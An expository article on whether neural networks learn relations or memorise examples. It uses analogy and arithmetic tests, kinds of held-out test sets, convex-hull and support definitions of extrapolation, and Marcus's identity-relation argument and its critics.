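# Analogy and Arithmetic as Tests of Whether Neural Networks Generalize Relations beyond Their Training Range

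## Learning a relation and memorising examples

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the steps. When it answers correctly, it may have learned a relation that holds for every item of some kind, for instance that the second number is always three more than the first. Or it may have memorised its examples and answered a new question by using the closest one. These explanations are hard to tell apart on questions that resemble the training examples. Analogy problems ("A is to B as C is to what?") and sums make it easier, because an experimenter can train a network on small values and test it on values far larger than any in training, where memorised examples are of little help.

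The tests grew out of a dispute in cognitive science. One camp held that the human mind applies explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. Some connectionists thought that networks of simple units could achieve the same results without such rules. A network that had only memorised its training examples would have been weak evidence for that view, so the dispute came to depend largely on how networks handled unfamiliar items.

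### Networks, training and tests

A neural network's units are arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The first layer receives numbers, each later layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer produces the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves.

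Networks differ in how they process their input. In a feedforward network, activity travels only from input to output. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds part of its previous state back in, so it keeps a trace of earlier items. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with adjustable gates that control how much of that trace it keeps, overwrites or passes on at each step. A transformer, the design behind most leading AI models, processes many items of a sequence together and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each item matters when processing the others. All of these count as standard networks if they contain no component designed for the relation being tested.

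Neural networks operate on numbers, so words and pictures must first be converted into lists of numbers. An embedding represents each item as such a list, which can be pictured as a point in space, with similar items close together.

A perfect score on the training examples is weak evidence that a network has learned a relation. Marcus (1998) notes in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that a network with enough resources and training can memorise any set of examples in which each input has exactly one output. Experimenters therefore keep some examples back as a test set. They often draw these at random from the same pool as the training examples, but in tests of relations they may instead choose items that differ from the training examples in a particular respect, such as size.

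### Relations as steps

A relation is a rule that can hold between different sets of items, and an instance is one set that satisfies it. For example, "three more than" is a relation, and 5 and 2 are an instance of it. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) describe a relation as a function that takes a pair of objects and returns how they relate, such as "same" or "different". They illustrate it with the pattern ABA, which "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" both follow even though they share no objects.

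In a four-term analogy, written A:B::C:D, the relation between A and B has to match the one between C and D. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, gave this idea a geometrical form. They treated concepts as points in a space where closeness stands for similarity, and a relation as the step from one point to another, with its length and its direction. The analogy holds when the two steps are equal:

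B − A = D − C

The missing term is then D = C + B − A. Two equal steps span a parallelogram, hence the name parallelogram model.

Their first illustration puts eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with Son at (0, 0, 0), Daughter at (0, 0, 1) and Uncle at (1, 1, 0). For Son:Daughter::Uncle:? the formula gives (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), the corner for Aunt.

The model also predicted people's choices fairly well. Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from ratings of how dissimilar the animals are. They gave 35 students problems such as RAT:PIG::GOAT:? with four animals to choose from. About 71% of first choices fell on the animal nearest the point the model computed, and fewer than 5% on the one farthest from it. In a second experiment, they paired analogies that share no animal but lead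 to almost the same point, such as GORILLA:DEER::BEAR:? and BEAVER:SHEEP::DOG:?. If only the computed point matters, students choosing from the same list of animals should distribute their choices the same way for both problems. They mostly did, though a few pairs departed from the prediction by more than chance would readily explain.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson also distinguished remembering from reasoning, and the distinction applies to networks. Someone asked "Who is the father of your country?" may recall George Washington as a stored fact. Without that fact, the person can work out an answer from the form of the question, and the same procedure would work for the father of a state or the mother of a country.

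Addition is a relation that holds among three numbers A, B and C when A + B = C. It is closely related to the four-term analogy, because the parallelogram formula gives A + B as the answer to 0:A::B:?.

Word analogies have a weakness as a test, because a program can solve some of them without using the relation being tested. Programs such as word2vec build an embedding for each word from the words that surround it in large bodies of text. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths point out in *Parallelograms revisited* that these programs never train on analogies, yet queen − king + man lands very close to woman. They also compared this parallelogram method with a cruder one that looks for a word similar to one of the given terms. The parallelogram was relatively good at predicting people's most frequent answers, but the cruder method generally matched the whole spread of answers better. Woman is already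 close to man, so a program can find it without using the step from king to queen.

A well-chosen wrong answer prevents a learner from solving an analogy by association alone. Kollias and McClelland (2013), in *Context, cortex, and associations*, discuss the problem PIG:BOAR::DOG:? with WOLF and CAT as the options. The correct answer is WOLF, which is the wild counterpart of DOG as BOAR is of PIG, but CAT is more strongly associated with DOG.

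### What examples leave open

Suppose a learner has met four pairs: 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8. What should it answer for 7? Most people would say 7. Marcus points out that 6 is equally consistent with the examples, since the rule could be "copy the number if it is even, otherwise subtract one". Nor do the possibilities end there. The formula

x + k(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6)(x − 8)

reproduces all four pairs for every value of k, because the product is zero at each trained input. At 7 it gives 7 − 15k, which can be any number one likes (k = 1/15 yields Marcus's 6). A fifth pair would eliminate most of these formulas, and infinitely many others that fit all five pairs would remain.

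So something besides the examples has to select the answer. Inductive bias is the general term for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. Every learner has such a bias, which may come from how its units connect, how the input is encoded or how it is trained. A network that answers 6 has made no logical error, but its bias differs from that of people. Marcus went on to argue, partly from simulations, that the standard networks of his day differed from people in this way.

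Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, showed such biases using the simplest task available, reproducing the input. They trained three networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. All three reproduced new digits well, but only one, a convolutional network, came reasonably close to copying other kinds of image. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The other two were fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own link to every unit of the next layer.

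Zhang and colleagues then cut the training set down to a single image, a 7. Convolutional networks of up to five layers still learned to copy quite different pictures, with some flaws at the edges, whereas a 20-layer one returned the 7 whatever the input. Copying the input and always producing a 7 both give the correct output for the training example, so that example doesn't determine which one a network learns. Here the result depended on depth, but the amount of data also matters, because a 20-layer convolutional network did learn to copy when it trained on all 60,000 digits.

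A learner can also fall between memorising examples and following a rule. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) treats these as the ends of a scale and proposes a way to place a learner on it. For example, suppose green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep". A learner sees a green diamond (dax) and a purple diamond (fep), and then has to name a green circle. The circle shares only its colour with the green diamond and nothing with the purple one, so a colour rule and overall similarity both lead to "dax". Adding a purple circle, labelled "fep", to the training examples doesn't affect a learner that uses the colour rule. A learner that goes by similarity to stored examples now has conflicting evidence, because the green circle matches the dax in colour and the new fep in shape. The drop in accuracy between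 the two conditions measures how much the learner relies on stored examples.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested a simple version with points on a plane and found almost no drop for linear models and a large drop for a statistical method that works by similarity. Feedforward networks fell in between, with larger networks closer to the similarity-based method. Across these and other experiments with text and images, they judged standard networks to be example-based overall.

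### Three learners on one problem set

Suppose three learners are trained on the relation "three more than" with four examples: 10→13, 20→23, 30→33 and 40→43. A lookup table stores the pairs and answers only when an input exactly matches a stored one. A nearest-neighbour learner also stores the pairs, but it answers every input with the output of the closest stored input. A rule learner infers the rule x + 3 from the examples.

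| Question | Right answer | Lookup table | Nearest neighbour | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (in training) | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 22 (new, between trained values) | 25 | no answer | 23 | 25 |
| 90 (new, beyond trained values) | 93 | no answer | 43 | 93 |

All of them answer correctly for 20. At 22 the lookup table fails and the nearest-neighbour learner is off by 2, which lenient marking may accept. If the test is multiple choice and offers 25, 5 and 60, the nearest-neighbour learner passes because its stored answer, 23, is closest to 25. More training data makes the difference even harder to see. With an example at every even number from 10 to 40, the learner's error on any whole number in that range would be at most 1.

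For an input of 90, the nearest-neighbour learner answers 43 instead of 93, and extra examples between 10 and 40 do not reduce this error of 50. Only a learner that has the rule will answer such a question correctly, provided that the experimenter asks for the number itself or chooses the wrong options carefully. If the options are 93, 48 and 70, the nearest-neighbour learner picks 48, the closest to 43. If they are 93, 120 and 150, it picks 93 and is marked correct even though it has not learned the relation.

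In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) tested whether people learn a relation or only memorise examples. Their 108 students learned to predict how much arousal a given amount of an unknown substance would cause. The amounts could range from 0 to 100, but those used in training all lay between 30 and 70. For some students, the correct prediction was 2.2 times the amount plus 30. The correct prediction for an amount of 90 was therefore 228, while a learner that could only repeat stored answers would predict at most about 184, the value at 70. The students' predictions went well beyond the answers they had learned and followed the general shape of the function, with some systematic deviations.

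However, the model that best approximated their behaviour beyond the trained amounts stores associations during training and extends them along a straight line only when a new question requires it, so it is not a pure rule learner. Such a learner would also answer 93 when asked about 90. A correct answer there rules out the lookup table and the nearest-neighbour learner, but it does not show that the learner formed the rule "add three" during training.

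Numerical analogies and arithmetic suit this sort of test better than most tasks do. Their right answers are exact, so 23 in place of 25 is plainly wrong, whereas tasks with words require human judgements, and people disagree. A program can also generate as many instances as needed, so an experimenter can withhold every value above some limit and still have plenty to train on. Most importantly, the relation stays the same when every item changes. For example, adding 3 takes 10 to 13 and 90,010 to 90,013. Few everyday categories behave like that. If a photograph of a cat differs enough from those in training, people may no longer agree that it shows a cat, and a network's failure on it would be hard to interpret.

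## What counts as outside the training range

"Outside the training range" is easy to define for a single number. If a network is trained on values from 10 to 40, then 90 is outside the range. Most test problems contain several numbers, or words or pictures, so an item can be new in one respect and familiar in another. For example, the training data may include 7 and 8 hundreds of times but never the sum 7 + 8. A good score therefore means little unless we know how the test items differed from the training data.

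### Kinds of held-out test set

Suppose a network trains on analogies and sums made of the numbers 0 to 9. The table gives examples of what an experimenter might hold out for the test.

| Test set | Analogy | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | 2:5::4:7, one of a random 20% of problems | 3 + 4, one of a random 20% of problems |
| New combination of seen values | 2:5::6:9, when 2:5 and 6:9 occurred only in separate problems | 7 + 8, when 7 and 8 occurred only beside a 0 |
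| Unseen value inside the range | 3:5::6:8, when no problem contained a 5 | 5 + 2, when no problem contained a 5 |
| Translation | 12:15::14:17 (2:5::4:7 with 10 added) | 13 + 14 (3 + 4 with 10 added to each operand) |
| Scale | 20:50::40:70 (2:5::4:7 times 10) | 30 + 40 (3 + 4 times 10) |
| Greater length | abcde:edcba::fghij:jihgf, after reversing pairs of letters | 345 + 172, after sums of one-digit numbers |
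| New symbol | rose:rose::blicket:blicket, when "blicket" is a new word | § + 0 = §, when § is a new sign |
| New relation or attribute | a step in brightness, after steps in size | adding the lengths of two lines, after adding numbers of dots |

If 3 + 4 is held out at random, a lookup table cannot answer it, but a model that relies on similar examples can, because 3 + 5, 2 + 4 and 4 + 3 are probably all in the training set. Mondal, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Cell Code*, held out 20% of the problems in their training range this way and built separate test sets for values beyond it. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) gives models the operands and final value of an expression and has them restore the missing operators. It excludes test problems that reorder the operands of a training problem, as 3 + 4 does with 4 + 3, because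 no test expression uses the same collection of operands as a training expression, in any order.

A stricter test withholds whole families of combinations. If every training sum contains a zero, as in 7 + 0 and 0 + 8, the training examples closest to 7 + 8 have the answers 7 and 8, so copying one gives an answer far from 15. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with images. A network learned to draw two shapes from a list of their properties, and in every training image at least one shape had a fixed standard form. The network scored 0.95 on images of that kind, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to always giving the average image. Across all combinations it scored −0.50, while a network designed to draw each shape separately and then overlay them scored 0.95.

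A learner can pass even a test on new combinations without being able to add in general. It could store one number for each digit in each position, twenty in all, and add the two that apply. It would get all hundred sums right but have nothing stored for 12. Withholding a value such as 5 from training entirely exposes this strategy within the range too, because the learner would have nothing stored for it. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) did this in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, using picture puzzles modelled on an IQ test. They trained networks on every other shade or size and tested them on those in between. A learner that fits a smooth curve through its examples can still pass, because the right answer for 5 lies between those for 4 and 6.

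Translation adds a constant c to every term, which moves the values out of the range but doesn't change the steps of an analogy, because (B + c) − (A + c) = B − A. A learner that copies neighbours fails this test, and so does one whose curve flattens out beyond the training data. But a learner that has stored the trained steps and only checks whether two of them match could pass. Multiplying every term by k makes this strategy harder to use, because it also multiplies the steps by k. Not every scaled problem is out of range, though. Doubling 1:2::3:4 gives 2:4::6:8, which may already be in the training data of a network trained on 0 to 9, so the average score on a scale split can include easy items. A learner that extends a straight line, like the model that best fitted the students in DeLosh and colleagues' study, could pass both kinds of test.

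In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) used pictures of squares whose brightness, size and position were each divided into 42 levels, and trained on the lowest seven. Their translation split tested on the five further blocks of seven levels, and their scale split tested on the training levels multiplied by 2 to 6. Mondal and colleagues built similar splits for points on a grid.

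Sums need more care because they stay true when every term is scaled, but not when the same number is added to every term. Multiplying each term of 2 + 3 = 5 by 10 gives 20 + 30 = 50, but adding 10 to each term gives 12 + 13 = 15, which is false. The experimenter has to shift the operands and recalculate the answer, or choose problems by the size of the answer, as Mondal and colleagues did. Problems chosen by their answers can still have operands from the training range. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, the operands always lie between 1 and 9, and only the value of the expression changes, from 0–101 in the training range to 102–201 outside it.

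A model cannot add longer numbers by memorizing whole problems, because each extra digit per operand multiplies the number of possible problems by a hundred. Several models in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) added numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested, after training on numbers of at most three digits. Sums of moderate length are easier than they look. A carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which is true of one random pair in ten. A model that used only the previous three places would lack the information to determine about one carry in a thousand. It would usually get a 20-digit sum right, but a 5,000-digit sum would contain about five carries it could not determine.

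A claim that test inputs are longer than those in training also needs to specify the task, because the network may have seen inputs of that length on another task. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition failed beyond their training length, but they handled longer additions when they were also trained on related tasks with longer inputs.

Strategies tied to particular items fail on a new symbol, though the symbol's parts may or may not also be new. New attributes test whether a relation is tied to the features on which the network learned it. Barrett and colleagues, for example, excluded all puzzles with a rule about the colour of shapes from one training set, then included such a rule in every test puzzle. The network could still have seen each kind of rule applied to other attributes, such as a progression in size, so passing the test shows that it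 can apply a known relation to a new attribute. An entirely new relation can be tested only if the problem shows an example of it, as A:B does in an analogy. A sum with an unfamiliar operator has no right answer because nothing in it shows what the operator does.

### Distribution, support and convex hull

Researchers call many of these tests out-of-distribution, but the term covers very different degrees of novelty. A distribution specifies how often each input occurs. If nine in ten training sums are small and the test uses all sums equally, the distributions differ, yet a lookup table of the training sums may still answer every test question. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) separate this case from inputs outside the support, which the training source could never produce. As *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026)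 points out, a sequence of 100 symbols is outside the support if training stopped at 16. The guarantees of classical learning theory, which assume a single distribution, then fail completely.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, where convex means that a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. A point x belongs to the hull of the points x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

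x = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1

For a single number, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. A value withheld from the middle of that interval, such as 5, is inside the hull but outside the support.

With two operands, a new combination of familiar numbers can fall inside or outside the convex hull of the training data. If every training sum contains a zero, the training points lie along two edges of a grid, and their hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 9). Both 3 + 4 and 7 + 8 are outside the support, but (3, 4) lies inside the triangle and (7, 8) lies outside it.

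"Extrapolation" has no agreed meaning here. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) uses the word for any prediction outside the support, while *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses it only for points outside the hull. Predicting the withheld 5 is extrapolation under the support definition and interpolation under the hull definition. Only the hull definition matches the ordinary sense of going beyond the most extreme trained values.

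Describing a problem differently can also change its type, and Netanyahu and colleagues use this to turn a value outside the support into a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose a network has learned x + 3 for x from 0 to 9 and must answer for 12. It can treat 12 as a starting value of 7 plus a difference of 5. Training included the value 7 and pairs of values that differ by 5, such as 4 and 9, but never this starting value with this difference, because their sum, 12, is outside the training range.

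The conversion works only if the answer is a sum of products in which one factor depends on the difference d and the other on the starting value s, and if training covers enough combinations of d and s. Here the answer is d × 1 + 1 × (s + 3), and a learner restricted to sums of this form can work out from its training examples that the answer for 12 is 15. But it can do so because the designer chose that form. The conversion also covers only inputs up to 18, because starting values and differences are each at most 9.

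### Marcus's training space and Elman's objection

Marcus drew the boundary differently. For inputs whose features are either on (1) or off (0), he defined the training space as all inputs composed entirely of feature values that occurred in training. If training contained [101] and [011], the input [111] lies inside the training space because each position held a 1 in at least one example. The input [110] lies outside because the last position was never 0.

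Marcus noted that [111] is not a linear combination of the training items. Multiplying the two training items by a and b and adding the results gives [a, b, a + b], so if the first two numbers are 1, the third must be 2. [111] is therefore also outside their convex hull. Marcus nevertheless informally called generalization within the training space "interpolation", so he used the word differently from the definition based on the hull. His boundary is closest to the test of new combinations, which a network may pass by handling familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements.

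One of Marcus's examples was a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships such as "Penny is the mother of Victoria". It trained on 100 of 104 facts and got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. The four test facts concerned people who had appeared in its training facts. Each person had their own unit, so a new family member would have required a unit that had never been on in training, which would have put the problem outside the training space. Marcus argued that standard networks fail in such cases, based on his simulations of the identity relation.

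Jeff Elman, who had devised one of the recurrent networks that Marcus criticised, objected in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998) that "outside the training space" can mean two things. In the sense he considered usual, a network must handle a familiar input in a new use, such as "boy" as the object of a verb when it appeared only as a subject in training. By Elman's account, Marcus used the phrase in a much narrower sense, in which the input has a perceptual feature that was absent from training, as if a network trained on visible light had to respond to infrared.

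Elman considered failures of this narrow kind appropriate, because animals fail in the same way. Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported in 1970 that cats reared without horizontal stripes failed to develop the neurons that respond to them. Adult speakers of Japanese have trouble telling "r" from "l". Elman argued that human infants may seem to do better than networks because anything new to them in the experiment is made up of features they know from elsewhere, whereas a network usually has no experience beyond the simulation.

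Elman considered the wider sense important and tested it. A recurrent network learned to predict the next word from 1,000 sentences of a small artificial language, in which "boy" was never an object. After 5,000 training steps, it still rated "boy" as much less likely after "the girl talks to" than other words for people. After 10,000 steps, it accepted "boy" there. The word had occurred in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the network had come to represent it similarly. Elman added that if "boy" were very frequent in other positions, the network would be less likely to accept it as an object.

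Elman's result shows that a network can transfer what it knows about one word to another, but it does not answer Marcus's objection, since "boy" had its own trained unit throughout. The comparison with cats is fair for a feature that is new to the senses, but less convincing for numbers. Another network Marcus discussed predicted which way a balance beam tips and had a separate unit for each number of weights from one to five. A person who has learned the task with five weights can manage six, and nothing about six weights is invisible to them. Six weights were like infrared light to that network only because the modeller had given each number its own unit.

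Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, made the corresponding point about words. People who read "A rose is a rose" and "A frog is a frog" readily complete "A blicket is a …" with "blicket". As a whole word, "blicket" is outside their training space, but its sounds and letters are familiar. Without evidence that people represent the word only as a whole, Hadley saw no reason to think they had left their training space.

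### How the input code changes the verdict

Marcus wrote that the training space depends on the representational scheme as well as the examples. For example, if a network trains on the numbers 0 to 9, whether 12 falls outside the training space depends partly on how the numbers are represented.

| Code | How 12 appears | What is new about it |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity | a single unit with the value 12 | the value exceeds every trained value |
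| One-hot | the unit for 12 is on, all others off | that unit was never on in training |
| Decimal digits | 1 followed by 2 | a tens digit other than 0, or a second digit |
| Binary digits | 1100 | only the combination of digits |

A one-hot code gives each number its own unit, which removes all information about size. Any two numbers are equally far apart, so 12 is no closer to 9 than to 0. If the experimenter had withheld 5 from training, it would be just as far outside the training space as 12, so a gap in the middle of the range would be no different from a value beyond its end.

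When numbers are written in decimal digits, whether 12 is outside the training space also depends on how the digits are encoded. If each position has its own units and 7 was written as 07 in training, the tens position has never held a 1, so 12 is outside the training space. If the network represents a digit the same way in every position and 7 was written without the zero, both digits of 12 appeared in training and only the length is new.

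In binary, 12 is inside the training space. The training numbers, 0 to 9, run from 0000 to 1001, and each of the four positions is 0 in some of them and 1 in others. Every number up to 15 is also inside, and 16 is the first number outside because it needs a fifth digit. But 12 is still not easy, because the digits worth 8 and 4 were never both 1 in training. The network has to handle a new combination of digits, whereas if 12 were represented as a single quantity, it would have to handle a value beyond the training range.

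In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) measured how much the encoding of an input can matter. They trained two identical networks on the sine function between −π and π and tested them from π to 3π. One network received x itself, while the other received sin x and cos x, which place x on a circle where the test values fall on the same points as the training values. The two were equally accurate on the training interval, but beyond it the error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with sin x and cos x. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the better encoding, because sin x is the answer and the network only had to pass it on. It still shows that a change of encoding can turn extrapolation into interpolation without changing the network's design.

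A code can also help when the test values stay outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on x² between 1 and 2 and tested them up to 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns the curve into a straight line but leaves the test values outside the range. With this code, the error was 3.2% for a linear model, whose inductive bias was to continue a straight line, and 83.3% for a multilayer network, which did not have that bias.

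Current definitions separate the size of values from the length of inputs. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) defines length generalization as handling test sequences that are longer than any in training but have entries from the same range. Value generalization keeps the lengths the same and introduces magnitudes that never occurred in training. For a network that adds up lists, going from [3, 5, 2] to [3, 5, 2, 4, 1] tests length, and going to [30, 52, 21] tests value. The two can be tested separately when each number is a single entry. When a network reads numbers digit by digit, a larger number is often longer, so moving from 9 to 12 tests both at once.

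Hashemi and colleagues regard value generalization as the clearest evidence that a model has learned a rule rather than a lookup table. But their formal condition requires only that the test set include at least one value that never appears in training. Leaving a 5 out of the middle of the training range and testing on it would satisfy the condition, and so would a test set with a few new values among mostly old ones. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many new values there are and how far they lie from the trained ones.

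### Extrapolation in high dimensions

A more radical objection is that nearly everything neural networks do is extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the hull definition and start from a theorem about points spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N stays below it. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, the threshold at d = 100 is about 11 trillion points. Even small images contain several hundred numbers, so d is larger for them.

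Measurements on real images support this. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained network's 512-dimensional internal representation of images and looked at a few dimensions at a time. For handwritten digits, 95% of test images were inside the hull of the training images in 10 dimensions, 52% in 20 and 14% in 30. Networks classify such images very well, so the researchers concluded that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a network will generalize.

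Balestriero and colleagues argued that the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, even if images vary in only a few underlying ways. A curve with a single underlying variable, for example, can wind through a hundred dimensions. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the hull should then be measured in the underlying variables. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer from 128 units to eight or even four numbers with no real loss of accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that smaller space.

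Compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but some appear to fall inside it when a standard method projects them into two dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern, since the compressed activity kept the information the network needed for its answers. But he agreed that the hull is a poor guide to performance, and closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better.

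The argument is weak for relations among a few quantities. A sum has two numbers as input. If training includes 0 + 0, 0 + 9, 9 + 0 and 9 + 9, all hundred sums of one-digit numbers lie inside the hull, and 12 + 13 lies outside it however many of the hundred the network trains on. A four-term analogy has four numbers, but only three can vary freely because the parallelogram formula determines the fourth. In so few dimensions, an ordinary training set fills most of its range. With a single quantity, the chance that a new random value falls outside the range of N earlier ones is 2/(N + 1), or about 0.2% for a thousand examples. A translated test set is outside the hull by construction, and adding training examples from the old range doesn't change that.

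The convex hull stops being useful when inputs are coded as 0s and 1s, because every such input is a corner of a cube and any new one lies outside the hull of the rest. With a one-hot code for each operand, even a randomly withheld 3 + 4 counts as extrapolation. So does every test item in the usual experiments on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Marcus's training space still separates the withheld 3 + 4 from a sum with a number that never appeared in training.

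Pictures lie between these cases. Each image in the test by Webb and colleagues consists of 49,152 numbers, but only four variables change: a square's brightness, its size and its two coordinates. A square of in-between width is inside the hull when measured in these variables but outside it when measured in pixels, because no weighted average of other squares has the same sharp edges. A much wider square is outside by either measure. Webb and colleagues could use the four variables because they had generated the images themselves. They recorded how far outside the trained region each test block lay so that they could plot accuracy against distance.

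## The identity relation and the argument that standard networks cannot extend it

Identity is perhaps the simplest relation. A learner that has mastered it can copy any item, or tell whether two items are the same, without knowing anything else about them. Analogies depend on identity because A:B::C:D holds when the relation between A and B is the same as the relation between C and D. Marcus argued that the feedforward and recurrent networks of the 1990s could not extend identity outside their training space, and he attributed the failure to how their weights change during training. Other researchers have since built networks that do extend it, by changing the input code, the connections or the variety of training items. These changes bear on different steps of his argument.

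### Copying, roses and reversal

In the first simulation, a feedforward network had to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It had ten input units and ten output units, with ten hidden units between them. After training on all 1,024 numbers, it copied them correctly. Marcus then trained the same kind of network on even numbers only. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was never on. Given a string of ten 1s, the network returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help. Marcus informally showed a five-digit version to adults, who consistently copied the final 1, although "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fits the examples just as well.

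The second simulation used a recurrent network with one unit for each word. It learned to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When it then received "a blicket is a", the output unit for "blicket" stayed inactive. The network predicted "rose", "tulip" or no word in particular, depending on its random starting weights.

People who copy a final 1 have written many 1s before, so comparing them with the network may seem unfair. Marcus therefore trained a network to copy all numbers, including odd ones, and then to reverse strings, so that 11001 becomes 10011, using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd numbers. Reversal makes the last input digit the first output digit, which was 0 in every reversal example. Similarly, sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help the recurrent network complete "a blicket is a".

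Marcus concluded that a network can generalize a function only to items inside the training space for that function, and that experience with an item in another task does not help. People seem not to have this limit. From W X H → H X W and H K X → X K H, they readily infer that S O C becomes C O S, and they can also reverse a row of squiggles that are not letters.

### Why the weights do not carry over

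These networks learn by backpropagation, a method that measures the error at each output unit and works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. Let xᵢ be the activity of a unit that feeds output unit j, wᵢⱼ the weight between them, oⱼ the activity of the output unit and tⱼ its correct value. Training reduces the total squared error, ½ Σ(tₖ − oₖ)², where k runs over all output units. The weight wᵢⱼ affects only oⱼ, so the terms for all other output units drop out when one works out how the error depends on that weight. With the S-shaped activation function usual at the time, whose slope is oⱼ(1 − oⱼ), each training example changes the weight by

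Δwᵢⱼ = η · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) · xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps.

In this equation, the change is 0 whenever xᵢ is 0, so the weights from a unit that is never on keep their initial values. Marcus called this input independence, and it also holds for the weights from input to hidden units. The equation also doesn't include the target or activity of any other output unit, so output unit 3 can learn to copy its digit perfectly without affecting the weights into output unit 10. He called this output independence, and the two together training independence.

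Suppose the last output unit, which represents the final digit, starts at 0.5, its target is 0 and the learning rate η is 0.5. The error term is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. The weight from a hidden unit with activity 0.8 falls by 0.5 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.05, and the weight from an inactive hidden unit does not change. Each even number in training pushes the output unit in the same direction, until it stays near 0 for any input. In the test, the last input unit comes on for the first time. Its weights are still random, and training has not linked it to the last output unit.

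Writing the digits as −1 and 1 would remove the first obstacle, because no input would be 0 and every weight would change. But the last output unit would still have only one target throughout training.

The output units are connected through the hidden layer, because errors at all the outputs change the weights into each hidden unit. A network can therefore apply what it has learned about one word to another that occurs in similar contexts, as Elman's network did with "boy". Marcus accepted this kind of generalization but thought it worked for the wrong reason. He trained a recurrent network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, then gave it "John blickets". It predicted "Susan" and "Mary" about equally strongly, as a person might. He next trained it on "John blickets Susan", and its prediction of "Mary" grew weaker with every repetition. A person who hears that sentence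 repeatedly has no reason to find "John blickets Mary" less grammatical.

### Which steps concern the network and which the code

Marcus argued against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks can explain the mind without any machinery for manipulating symbols and variables. His argument can be condensed into three premises and a conclusion.

| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| People extend relations such as identity to arbitrary new items. | People |
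| For the models in question, some of these new items lie outside the training space. | The input code |
| A network that learns each weight independently cannot extend such a relation outside its training space. | The network and its learning rule |
| So these models do not explain how people extend such relations. | Conclusion |

The premise about the code holds if every new person, word or number gets a new unit. Items could instead be described by shared features, so that a new item is only a new combination of familiar features. Marcus answered that realistic new items often bring a new feature with them. He also pointed out that such patterns become ambiguous when a network has to give several answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. A network that names both of Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, turns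 on all four units, but the answer "Penny and Mike" would turn on the same four.

Another reply is to represent a number by the activity of a single unit. If the output is w times the input, the examples 2→2 and 4→4 fix w at 1, and the network then copies 7 or 7,000 as well. Marcus agreed that this works but objected that the unit is a variable and the connection is a copying operation, so the network carries out symbol manipulation instead of replacing it.

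Marcus developed the point in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. A network with one linear unit for each variable can represent only rules of the form f(x) = mx + b, so training only sets m and b. A network that spreads a variable over many units can represent identity too, but it can equally represent a mapping that copies some values and changes others. He therefore rejected the blanket claim that multilayer networks cannot represent rules, which is separate from the question of what they learn from a limited set of examples.

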